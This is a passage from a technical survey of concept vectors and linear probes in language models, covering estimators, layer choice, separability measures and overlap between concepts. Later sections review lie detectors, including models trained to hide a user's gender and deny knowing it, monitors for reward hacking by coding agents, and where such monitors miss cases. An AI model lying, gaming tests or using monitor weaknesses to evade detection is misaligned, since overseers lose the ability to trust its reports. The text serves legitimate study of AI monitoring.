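| A sparse autoencoder's feature for the concept | 0.695 |
| PCA on the concept texts alone | 0.652 |

The difference between the top two is not statistically significant. PCA scored low partly because these texts do not come in matched pairs and half of the random pairs contain no contrast. Zou and colleagues had recommended PCA on differences for paired texts that differ only in the concept. In the earlier tests on contradictory answers, where the pairs were matched that closely, PCA came within two points of a method designed for the purpose. PCA on the concept texts alone finds how those texts differ from one another, and there is little reason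 for that difference to be the concept.

A more serious problem is that a classifier using only word counts reached 0.914, so most of what the vectors detected could be found without the model's activations. The benchmark takes its concepts from labels for sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say lean toward single words, and the two sets of training replies come from different writers. A tie between two estimators on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that they would tie on a concept like honesty.

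Zou and colleagues compared five methods on a dataset about utility, which contains pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. The methods were PCA, logistic regression, the difference in means, a clustering method and a single subtraction of "Hate" from "Love". According to Nguyen and Leng's summary, the difference in means was among the top two at classifying the scenarios. It came first at both changing the model's behavior and erasing the concept, where the worst-case argument predicts an advantage.

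Nguyen and Leng also replaced PCA with their sum of scaled differences in Zou and colleagues' method. This raised the average TruthfulQA accuracy of three Llama 2 chat models from 60.7% to 62.3%. In another test, they added vectors for "female" and "uppercase" to Llama 2, but those built with PCA pushed the model toward male and lowercase words instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested directions meant to separate correct from incorrect programs. The model had to give the highest score to the one correct program among four. Across four models, the difference in means did better than PCA on both HumanEval and BigCodeBench, but the choice of estimator accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy on HumanEval and 14% on BigCodeBench. The choice of token accounted for 6% and 20%, respectively.

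### Which token

Every token has its own activation, so researchers have to choose which ones to use. Zou and colleagues usually used the last token of the prompt, but they also tried the token that names the concept, such as "happiness" in a question about how happy a scenario is. On the utility data with the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the last token gave 79.2% accuracy and the concept token 76.5%. When they added a misleading opinion to the prompt, accuracy fell to 67.8% at the last token but only to 74.6% at the concept token. The concept token's advantage was less reliable in the largest model, where it depended on which piece of the word "truthfulness" they used.

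Averaging over many tokens suits long texts. Scherbakov and colleagues average over all of a story's tokens after the first 50, presumably because the opening seldom shows which pole the story belongs to. Averaging doesn't always improve accuracy. With a difference in means and a plain prompt, Ribeiro and colleagues found that averaging over the program raised one model's accuracy on BigCodeBench from 48.6 to 74.8% but lowered another model's accuracy on HumanEval from 64.6 to 49.8%.

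In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used the model's attention to choose which token's activation to take. They worked with 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. Half of the prompts for each concept began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which open the assistant's turn. At each layer, they measured the total attention each of these four tokens gave to the opening instruction, and took the activation from the token with the highest total in any prompt.

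They tested whether the vectors could steer Llama 3.1 8B (a later section covers steering), and success depended heavily on which token the vectors came from. Vectors from the token used in earlier work succeeded for 99% of the moods but only 10% of the fears, while those from another token succeeded for about 73% and 75%. Choosing the token by attention raised the average across the five types of concept to 78%, compared with 61% for the best single token and 49% for the token used in earlier work. This method can't be used with matched stories, because it measures attention to an opening instruction and they have none.

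### Which layer

The usual way to choose a layer is to build a vector at every layer and keep the one that best separates a set of validation examples. Choosing by the test score instead overstates how well the vector works, because with 30 or 40 layers, one of them will score well partly by luck. Ribeiro and colleagues report results from both methods and treat the result chosen by test score as an upper bound. Scherbakov and colleagues chose layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 22 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, all between 44 and 61% of the way through the model.

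The best estimator can change with the layer, so a comparison at one layer may not hold at another. In the larger Gemma model, Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.955 for the difference in means and 0.933 for logistic regression at layer 20. At layer 31, logistic regression did better, with 0.942 compared with 0.921 for the difference in means.

### How many examples

A vector can classify well with far fewer stories than it takes for its direction to stabilize. Scherbakov and colleagues drew stories at random from each pole, built two vectors from separate draws, compared the vectors' directions, and tested them on held-out stories. The ranges cover the medians for three models.

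| Stories per pole | AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

A simple calculation reproduces the cosines. A vector built from N stories per pole is the true difference plus an error, and the squared length of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are nearly at right angles, so the expected cosine between two such vectors is roughly

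N / (N + k)

where k is the squared length of the error from a single story per pole, divided by the squared length of the true difference. A cosine of 0.43 at 8 stories gives a k of about 10.6. For 128 stories the formula then predicts 0.92, in the middle of the observed range.

It also explains why a rough direction is good enough for sorting. If two independent vectors have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.66 (the square root of 0.43) with the true direction. The rest of each vector is mostly at right angles to whatever distinguishes the poles, so it adds noise to the scores of both poles but hardly moves their averages.

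Using matched pairs of stories reduces the error because the shared characters and settings largely cancel. Scherbakov and colleagues also split the stories into separate sets while keeping each story with its counterpart. Vectors from different sets of 250 pairs had a median cosine of about 0.99, while the formula with a k of 10.6 predicts 0.96. The matched results correspond to a k of about 2.8, roughly a quarter as large.

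Some concepts need many more stories than others before their vectors converge. Two whole classes, "Honor, Shame & Facework" and "Classical Moral Dilemmas", converged slowly in every model. Four pairs were among the slowest 5% in every model: egoism versus altruism, loyalty versus betrayal, goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization (pursuing a different goal from the intended one), and truthfulness versus lying, which matters for safety work. Contrasts between leadership styles, or between uniformity and diversity, converged quickly.

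Vectors converged more slowly when the two poles had more similar word frequencies, and this similarity alone separated the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest almost perfectly. A story about lying uses much the same words as a story about telling the truth, so the average difference between them is small relative to the noise. Researchers can also estimate a direction's stability from just 8 stories per pole. Pairs whose 8-story vectors classified held-out stories better tended to have more stable directions with more data, with a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82.

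### Denoised vectors and distributions of vectors

Two proposals try to reduce the noise after the texts have gone through the model. In the first, *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites it as a weighted sum of learned directions (131,072 of them for Llama 3.1 8B). They compare each direction's average weight on the two poles, keep the 1,000 to 10,000 directions with the largest gaps and set the other weights to zero. They then rebuild the activations, add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and compute the vector from the result. For a difference in means, this amounts to writing the vector as a sum of learned directions and deleting the small terms.

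The measure of success was how much steering raised the share of answers showing the target behavior. The best setting for each concept increased this effect from 38 to 46 percentage points for coordination with other AIs and from 16 to 26 for sycophancy, but reduced it from 34 to 32 for refusal. Each figure is based on 50 prompts, so an 8-point improvement is four prompts, and choosing the best of four settings on those same prompts would produce some gain by chance. Five of the six concepts improved, which is mildly encouraging. Logistic regression benefited less consistently, and its effect for coordination fell from 24 points to 12 even with the best setting.

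The second proposal replaces the single vector with a distribution. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". They trained 1,000 logistic regressions per concept, each on a random sample of 2,000 texts. The average of the 1,000 weight vectors and the variance of each entry define a Gaussian distribution, which they call a Gaussian concept subspace. They then draw new vectors from near its center.

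The trained vectors for one concept had cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another. The drawn vectors had cosines above 0.93, unsurprisingly, because the draws stay close to the center. The drawn vectors classified texts about as well as the trained ones or slightly better. In a test that steered Llama 2 toward joyful film reviews, the average of the drawn vectors reached a peak joyfulness score of 2.98. A single logistic regression trained on all the data reached 3.02. The difference-in-means vector reached only 1.80, although the method has performed well elsewhere.

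So the cloud improved little on one well-trained vector, and averaging vectors sampled from it gives a single vector again. Its shape is also questionable, because treating each entry as independent gives individual entries a special status they don't have in the residual stream. The spread among the trained vectors is still useful as an error bar for the concept vector. If two vectors for the same concept have a cosine of only 0.8, a cosine of 0.8 between vectors for two different concepts is weak evidence that the model distinguishes them.

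## Measuring separability

A concept vector gives each text a score, and separability is how well those scores distinguish texts that express the concept (positives) from texts that do not (negatives). Measured separability depends on both the measure and the test texts. One probe described below has an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts like those it was trained on, but on real conversations, with false alarms limited to 1% of the negatives, it detects only 5% of the positives.

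### What each measure misses

Accuracy is the share of texts that fall on the correct side of a threshold, so it depends on the threshold and on how common the concept is. If 1 text in 1,000 is deceptive, a classifier that labels every text honest is 99.9% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on texts with the concept and its accuracy on texts without it, is 50%. Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common the concept is, but it still depends on the threshold.

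Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the texts lie from the threshold. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents. They trained two probes to distinguish a question alone from the same question with a document. The document was random for one probe and relevant for the other. Both probes were highly accurate, but with Llama 4 on trivia questions, the average distance from the threshold was 0.71 for random documents and 0.43 for relevant ones, after scaling all activations to length 1. A change in question style would probably push more of the texts with relevant documents across the threshold.

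*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses AUROC as its main measure because it needs no threshold, but acknowledges that a deployed lie detector needs a strict limit on false alarms. AUROC is a poor guide to performance under such a limit. It counts every case of a negative outscoring a positive equally, whereas the threshold needed to meet a strict limit depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring negatives. AUROC also reaches its maximum of 1 once every positive outscores every negative, so it can't show how wide the gap between them is.

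D-prime keeps growing as the gap between the two poles' average scores widens. When the poles have different spreads, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) divides this gap by the square root of the average of the two variances. Because d-prime depends only on averages and variances, a few extreme texts can distort it, and two sets of scores with the same d-prime can have very different tails.

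The ratio of between-class to within-class distance is the average distance between texts from different poles divided by the average distance between texts from the same pole, so it doesn't require a direction. In a space with many dimensions, this ratio can be close to 1, suggesting no separation, even when the poles are almost perfectly separable. Suppose each of 4,096 entries varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the poles differ by 4 along a single direction. Two texts from the same pole are typically √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5 apart, and two texts from different poles are √(8,192 + 16) ≈ 90.6 apart. The ratio is only 1.001, but projecting on the right direction gives a d-prime of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. The ratio is so low because it measures how much of the total variation the concept accounts for, which is tiny here.

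### Converting between the measures

If the scores in both poles follow bell curves with equal spread, d-prime determines all the other measures of the scores. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Pick one positive and one negative at random and subtract their scores. The difference averages d-prime standard deviations, and its own standard deviation is √2 times as large as that of a single score, because two independent variances add. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

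AUROC = Φ(d-prime / √2)

A threshold halfway between the two averages is half a d-prime from each, so

midpoint accuracy = Φ(d-prime / 2)

To limit false alarms to 1% of the negatives, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' average. Recall, the share of positives above the threshold, is then Φ(d-prime − 2.33).

| d-prime | AUROC | Midpoint accuracy | Recall at 1% false alarms |
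|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 69% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 93% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98% | 95% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.92, the detector misses almost two-thirds of the positives under a 1% limit. Between the last two rows, AUROC rises by only 0.015, while recall rises by 20 percentage points.

When the bell curves have different spreads, the AUROC formula still holds if d-prime uses the average variance, but the recall formula does not. With a gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for both positives and negatives, recall is 75%. If the negatives have a standard deviation of 1.3 and the positives 0.56, d-prime is still 3 and AUROC is still 0.983, but recall falls to 48% because more negatives have high scores.

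### Why separating the training texts proves little

Suppose a researcher has 200 texts, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers, and labels each text positive or negative by tossing a coin. A linear probe can almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly. It can do this with weights that give every positive text a score of 1 and every negative text a score of −1. Finding those weights means solving 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which are guaranteed a solution unless one activation is a weighted sum of the others, as when a text appears twice. This holds for any labeling, so perfect separation of the training texts is no evidence that the labels mean anything.

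The difference in means doesn't search for a boundary, but it has the same problem. Suppose all the entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the coin puts 100 texts in each group. The two averages differ slightly in every entry by chance, and 4,096 slight differences add up to a vector with a length of about 9. Along that vector the gap between the groups is also 9, while the spread within each group is still about 1. In general, pure noise gives the training texts a d-prime of about

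√(2D / n)

where D is the number of independent dimensions and n the number of texts in each group. A d-prime of 9 means an AUROC of 1 to many decimal places. On new texts the same vector has a d-prime of zero. Even with 1,000 texts per group, noise alone produces a d-prime of 2.9 and an AUROC of 0.98 on the texts used to build the vector.

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is weaker but still present. If D were 100 and each group had 100 texts, noise alone would give a training AUROC of 0.84.

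### Four controls

Separability should be measured on held-out texts that were not used to build the vector or choose the layer. Related texts should all go in the training set or all go in the test set. If two stories share a setup and only one is in the training set, any features of the setup captured by the vector will also affect the other story's test score. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) kept matched texts together when they used cross-validation to choose layers in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

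In a shuffled-label test, a researcher assigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure. The AUROC on held-out texts should then be close to 0.5, and a score well above that would indicate a leak between the training and test sets. When Scherbakov and colleagues ran this test on a classifier that used only words, they got 0.48 to 0.50. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 200 shuffles, a real score that is higher than every shuffled score gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

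A concept vector is informative to the extent that it separates the poles better than random directions do. In the example with 4,096 independent entries and a gap of 4, a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/64 with the correct direction, which gives a d-prime of about 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.52. With real activations, random directions can score much higher if the poles differ in length or tone, because the poles may then differ along many directions at once.

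The fourth control is a classifier that uses only the words in the text. If it does as well as the vector, the test texts are too easy to show that the model represents the concept. Wu and colleagues' benchmark included such a control, based on word counts, which nearly matched the best vectors. A later section covers results from such baselines.

### When positives are rare

A monitor that reads everything a model writes will see far more negatives than positives. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive texts and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and 1 text in 1,000 is deceptive. Of 100,000 texts, 100 are deceptive and 99,900 are honest:

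- correct alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- false alarms: 1% of 99,900 = 999

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. The monitor is still useful as a first filter, because a slower, more expensive check can go through 1,094 texts instead of 100,000 and will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. The monitor would be a bad basis for automatically punishing or shutting down a model.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall. If the scores are normally distributed, that means raising d-prime from 4.0 to 4.75. AUROC would rise from 0.998 to 0.9996, so a paper that rounds to two decimals would report 1.00 in both cases.

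Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest texts with no false alarms, because a detector with a rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of producing none on that many texts. Many deception datasets are much smaller.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of rarity by adding 3,600 negatives to each concept's test set, so that about 1% of the texts were positive. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most positives and most of the texts it flags are positive. For the difference in means, F1 fell from 0.90–0.93 on balanced data to 0.71–0.79. These are best-case figures, since the researchers set each threshold to maximize F1. The word-count classifier fell further, to 0.52–0.56. Its AUROC was only 0.03 lower than that of the vectors, so AUROC understated the advantage of activations over word counts.

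### Languages, genres and generators left out of training

Held-out texts from the same source as the training texts can share their quirks. To make the test harder, Scherbakov and colleagues built each vector from stories in four of their five languages and used it to sort the stories in the fifth. They also ran the test leaving out one of the ten genres or one of the two generator models. The ranges cover the medians for three models.

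| Left out | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| A language | 0.997–0.999 |
| A genre | 0.999–1.000 |
| A generator | 0.993–0.998 |

A vector built without one group of stories, such as fables, sorted that group's stories about as well as a vector built from the group itself. With equal numbers of training stories, the median difference in AUROC was 0.000 for languages and genres and at most 0.002 for generators, even though the two vectors typically had a cosine of only about 0.92.

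This is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on one language or one generator's style. But all the stories for a concept follow the same sentence or two of guidance, and each prompt asks for a clear example of one pole, so the test can't show how well a vector works on texts that weren't written to illustrate the concept. The scores are also so close to 1 that they can hardly distinguish a good vector from a slightly better one.

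### Searching chat and web text

Scherbakov and colleagues then looked for the concepts in text written for other purposes. They took 128,000 conversations between people and chatbots from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 128,000 web passages from OpenWebText. For each concept pair, they ranked the texts by their most extreme token scores, so a single strong phrase could put a text near the top, and kept the 128 highest-ranked texts for each pole. They then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check each candidate with its highest-scoring phrases marked. The model accepted a text if at least one phrase clearly expressed the right pole.

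All 1,036 concept pairs had at least one accepted example in each of the three model families, and at least 1,025 had 16 or more from a single collection. Style contrasts, such as formality versus casualness, produced the most examples, while specialized pairs, such as safe memory access versus memory errors in code, produced the fewest.

For each pole, the judge saw only the top 0.1% of a collection. If 5,000 conversations expressed a concept, at least 4,872 of them never reached the judge, and a vector that gave them all low scores would have passed. The test therefore measures how often the strongest detections are right and doesn't estimate how many cases the vector misses.

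The judge accepted 49 to 54% of the candidates. That is about 500 times better than picking texts at random for a concept that appears in 1 text in 1,000, but no better than random for one that appears in half of all texts. Judging a random sample of texts as well would have shown how much better than chance the result was for each concept. The judge was also told which pole each phrase was supposed to express, which may have made it more lenient, and a text with several marked phrases had several chances to pass.

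### High stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B for three concepts: deception, sycophancy, and whether a situation is high-stakes. They measured AUROC and recall at a 1% false alarm rate, both on texts similar to the training set and, as a harder test, on texts from elsewhere. They trained the high-stakes probes on single prompts written by GPT-4o, and the harder test used 2,984 real conversations. They trained the sycophancy probes on replies to professors who stated beliefs about cities, translations, companies and other facts. In the harder test, the professors made claims about arithmetic.

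The last column of the table gives the recall that the bell-curve formula predicts from each AUROC. The attention probe is a form of logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token.

| Probe | Test texts | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, logistic regression | Similar prompts | 0.993 | 86% | 87% |
| High stakes, logistic regression | Real conversations | 0.774 | 5% | 10% |
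| Sycophancy, difference in means | Similar claims | 0.976 | 86% | 68% |
| Sycophancy, difference in means | Arithmetic | 0.879 | 20% | 25% |
| Sycophancy, attention probe | Arithmetic | 0.861 | 5% | 21% |

On real conversations, the high-stakes probe still ranked a high-stakes text above a low-stakes one 77% of the time, but it was nearly useless under a strict limit on false alarms. The last two rows have almost the same AUROC, yet one probe detected four times as many cases as the other. The formula predicts recall fairly well for some probes but badly for the attention probe on arithmetic, presumably because some candid replies got very high scores. Anyone who plans to use a probe as an alarm should therefore measure recall at the intended false-alarm rate.

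### Detecting lies

For deception, Bajwa and Poesio followed a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They put each fact in two prompts, after an instruction to be honest in one and deceptive in the other, cut the last five words of the fact, and recorded the activations on the rest of the fact.

They then tested the probes on two other datasets, and the probes worked well only on the one where the contrast had the same form as in training. In that dataset, AI Liar, each honest and deceptive pair contains the same answer, and only the background facts determine whether it is a lie. For example, a sales assistant tells a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is true in one version and false in the other. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95. In the other dataset, the model plays characters with a reason to lie, and the honest and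 deceptive answers differ. The best probe there had an AUROC of 0.706 and detected 8% of the lies at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.964 on the same role-playing set with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Bajwa and Poesio consider model size the most plausible reason for the gap. But in an experiment they cite on high-stakes detection, the same probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on a 70B one. If model size has a similar effect on deception detection, it explains only a small part of the gap.

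The original work also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly, using the 99th percentile of individual token scores instead of the 99th percentile of the responses' average scores. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing set was 73%. Small changes, such as using a different layer, also changed recall substantially.

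Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then tested lie detectors in two settings. In the first, they prompted 31 open models to lie about trivia questions the models could answer correctly. In the second, they trained 13 models to hide something. One of these models assumed the user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating into French, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The models' written reasoning showed that they had the information they denied having, but some of the lie labels may still be wrong.

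The researchers set the threshold for each detector in the table so that it would flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. The first detector is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, a new probe, reads the activation as the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favors each answer to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, without using activations. The table gives medians, and the prompted figures come from the models before the researchers trained them.

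| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, but balanced accuracy was 0.52 for Apollo's probe and 0.65 for the new one. Their thresholds may explain the difference. With equal bell curves, the conversion formulas show that an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold, close to the new probe's result, but only 0.54 at a threshold with 1% false alarms, close to Apollo's. On prompted lies, Apollo's probe did about as well as the best threshold would allow. The same way of setting the threshold thus gave very different results on prompted and trained lies, so a 1% false-alarm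 rate on ordinary replies is a poor guide to the rate on honest answers to pointed questions.

The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. Apollo's probe performed close to chance even when ordinary models were simply prompted to hide the user's gender, so it apparently doesn't detect this kind of lie. The new probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same prompted lies, which suggests that the training itself made lies harder for it to detect. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

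When the lies came from prompts, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across the 31 models. Nobody has shown that this holds for lies that a model learned in training.

### Detecting reward hacking

Ideally, a monitor for reward hacking would flag it before the model submits its work. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a method that scores each token as the model writes, using simple classifiers on the features of a sparse autoencoder. In the paper's results, which all come from a single benchmark, signs of hacking often appeared in the activations before the final output and persisted while the model reasoned. The timing differed between models, so a rule about when to check one model may not suit another.

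Scherbakov and colleagues used their concept vectors to score coding agents during tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one task, the tests contradicted the written specification. The researchers ran three models 32 times on each of two tasks and averaged the scores at each turn. In Qwen3-8B, the scores for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose when the agent ran the tests and fell when it went back to editing. Fear scores rose during the task in all three models.

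These patterns are suggestive, but the experiment didn't test detection. The researchers did not compare runs in which the agent cheated with runs in which it didn't, so there is no AUROC or false-alarm rate. They also measured each score relative to its average within the same run, so an agent set on cheating from the first turn to the last would have looked normal throughout.

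## Why different concepts overlap

A vector that separates warm stories from cold ones almost perfectly may still fail to distinguish warmth from empathy. Most of the AUROCs in the previous section come from testing a concept against its opposite, and such a test may not include any text that is empathetic without being warm. Ordinary text contains many related concepts, and how often they trigger a monitor for one concept depends partly on how much the concepts' vectors overlap.

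### The arithmetic of crosstalk

Suppose concept vectors u and v have length 1 and cosine similarity c. If an activation moves a distance of 10 along u, its projection on v changes by 10 × c. This is called crosstalk, after the engineering term for a signal on one line leaking into another. The part of v perpendicular to u is v − cu. Its squared length is 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c², so its length is √(1 − c²).

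In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found several vectors close to the one for warmth versus coldness. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Compared with warmth versus coldness | Cosine | Change in score from a shift of 10 along warmth | Length of the unshared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy versus indifference | 0.943 | 9.4 | 0.33 |
| Emotional availability versus withdrawal | 0.887 | 8.9 | 0.46 |
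| Care versus harm | 0.850 | 8.5 | 0.53 |
| Median of the other 1,035 pairs | 0.163 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

A shift toward warmth raises the empathy score 94% as much as it raises the warmth score. A high empathy score could therefore come from a text that is empathetic, warm or caring. Scherbakov and colleagues advise treating a high score as evidence for a concept, not proof. Their coding agent's scores for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose and fell together, which may be partly because the two vectors were detecting the same signal.

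This arithmetic applies to scores but predicts behavior poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each and measured the effects on 67 behaviors. The plain cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of the two behaviors is steered, while the cosine is symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

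### How 1,036 concepts are arranged

The median cosine of 0.163 is about ten times the typical size for random directions in Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. Much of this background overlap comes from a few directions that many concepts share. Scherbakov and colleagues found these directions by applying a method closely related to PCA to the concept vectors. Each shared direction, or mode, accounts for a share of the vectors' total squared length, which they call energy. These are the six largest modes in Llama 3.1 8B.

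| Mode | Share of energy | Example of an aligned concept pair |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (good versus bad) | 22.8% | Earning trust versus breaking trust |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols versus improvisation |
| Authenticity | 10.0% | Authenticity versus inauthenticity |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Influence-seeking versus influence-avoidance |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Admitting uncertainty versus feigning certainty |
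| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Conformity versus independence |

If the 1,036 vectors pointed in random directions, even the largest mode would account for only about 0.2% of the energy. The same six modes appear in the same order in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, where valence accounts for 23.8% and 24.6% of the energy, respectively. These six modes still leave out a lot of detail, since it takes 46 modes to reach 90% of the energy in Qwen3-8B.

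Two vectors that both align closely with a shared mode must also be similar to each other, even if their concepts otherwise differ. The vector for earning versus breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with the valence mode, and the vector for collaboration versus sabotage has a cosine of 0.87. These are angles of about 26 and 29.5 degrees, so the two vectors are at most about 55.5 degrees apart, and their cosine with each other is at least 0.57.

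Scherbakov and colleagues used Amazon reviews to test whether "valence" was a good name for the leading mode. They subtracted the average activation for one-star reviews from the average for five-star reviews, which gave a sentiment direction that didn't depend on the stories. Its cosine with the average of all the concept vectors, which closely follows the leading mode, was about 0.3. That is far above chance, but the two directions share only about 9% of their squared length, so the mode contains much more than the sentiment of product reviews.

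The concepts also form families. Scherbakov and colleagues treated each pole as a separate point and grouped points that were among each other's nearest neighbors. In Qwen3-8B, the average cosine within the 15 families they named ranged from 0.38 for creativity and imagination to 0.76 for cooperation and compromise, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size. The families cut across the researchers' original categories. One includes correct code, conscientiousness and reliability. Another includes avoiding oversight, anonymity and corporate secrecy, which complicates safety monitoring because many people have innocent reasons to be anonymous.

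This arrangement is nearly the same in all three model families. Scherbakov and colleagues listed each concept's cosine similarities with the other 1,035 and compared the lists between models, finding a median rank correlation of 0.987. But all the models were given the same stories, so if the generators tended to make warm characters empathetic, the same overlap would show up in every model.

### Distinct vectors, indistinct texts

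Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether concepts as similar as warmth and empathy, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.943, could be two noisy estimates of a single direction. They split each concept's stories in half, built a vector from each half, and used the disagreement between the halves to estimate the noise in the full vector. They then measured the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbor, comparing only vectors from different halves so that shared sampling noise could not make two concepts look more alike. They expressed both the noise and this distance as the sine of an angle. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbor was more than 2.4 times the noise.

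So the vectors are distinct, but they are averages over a thousand stories per pole, and a monitor has to judge one text at a time. Suppose texts scatter equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Warm texts center on a point 2 units along the warmth vector, cold texts on a point 2 units the other way, and empathetic texts on a point 2 units along the empathy vector. Warm and cold texts are 4 units apart, which gives a d-prime of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. The distance between the centers of the warm and empathetic texts is

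2 × √(2 − 2 × 0.943) ≈ 0.68

Even the best direction for telling warm texts from empathetic ones has a d-prime of only 0.68 and an AUROC that is also 0.68. Averaging 500 texts divides the scatter by about 22, so the averages of 500 warm and 500 empathetic texts would have a d-prime of about 15. The same data can therefore show clearly that the two vectors differ, even though a monitor could not reliably tell whether a single text is warm or empathetic.

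Real activations don't scatter equally in all directions, so a classifier that accounts for this, such as discriminant analysis, could do better. One could test this directly by training a classifier to tell the warm stories from the empathetic ones, using some of the published stories, and measuring its AUROC on held-out stories.

### Where the overlap comes from

Some of the overlap comes from the meanings of the concepts. Warm people usually show some empathy, so stories generated about a warm character tend to include both qualities. The difference in means then mixes the two, even if the model represents them separately. If the model had perpendicular directions for warmth and empathy, and each set of stories contained 0.7 units of the other quality for every unit of its own, the warmth vector would be (1, 0.7) and the empathy vector (0.7, 1). Their cosine would be 1.4 / 1.49, or 0.94,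 almost exactly the value in Qwen3-8B. A high cosine between two concept vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish the concepts.

The model may also place concepts close together because they occur together in its training text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a small network whose features were all known. Each feature was the presence or absence of one of 10,000 common words in a chunk of Wikipedia text. The network had to compress the full list into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Words that tend to appear together ended up with similar directions, so "December" in a chunk helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle, as they do in some language models.

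Related words overlapped only when space was short or the training penalized large weights. With 200 numbers to represent the 10,000 words, the network grouped them into clear clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added the penalty. Language models are usually trained with such a penalty, so the same thing could plausibly happen in them. The overlap saves space by helping the network guess whether "Christmas" is present, but it also makes a Christmas detector respond to text about December that doesn't mention Christmas.

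Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. On its own, it causes only weak interference between concepts. If 100 other concepts of equal strength are active in a text and their directions are random, each has a typical cosine of 0.016 with the concept of interest. Because positive and negative contributions partly cancel, the total interference is typically about √100 × 0.016, or 16% of one concept's strength. The number of concepts active at once matters much more than the number stored. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that the dimensions needed for accurate linear readouts grow roughly with the square of the number active but only with the logarithm of the number stored. A shortage of dimensions might explain a cosine of 0.05, but it cannot explain one of 0.943 unless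 related concepts are also pushed toward similar directions.

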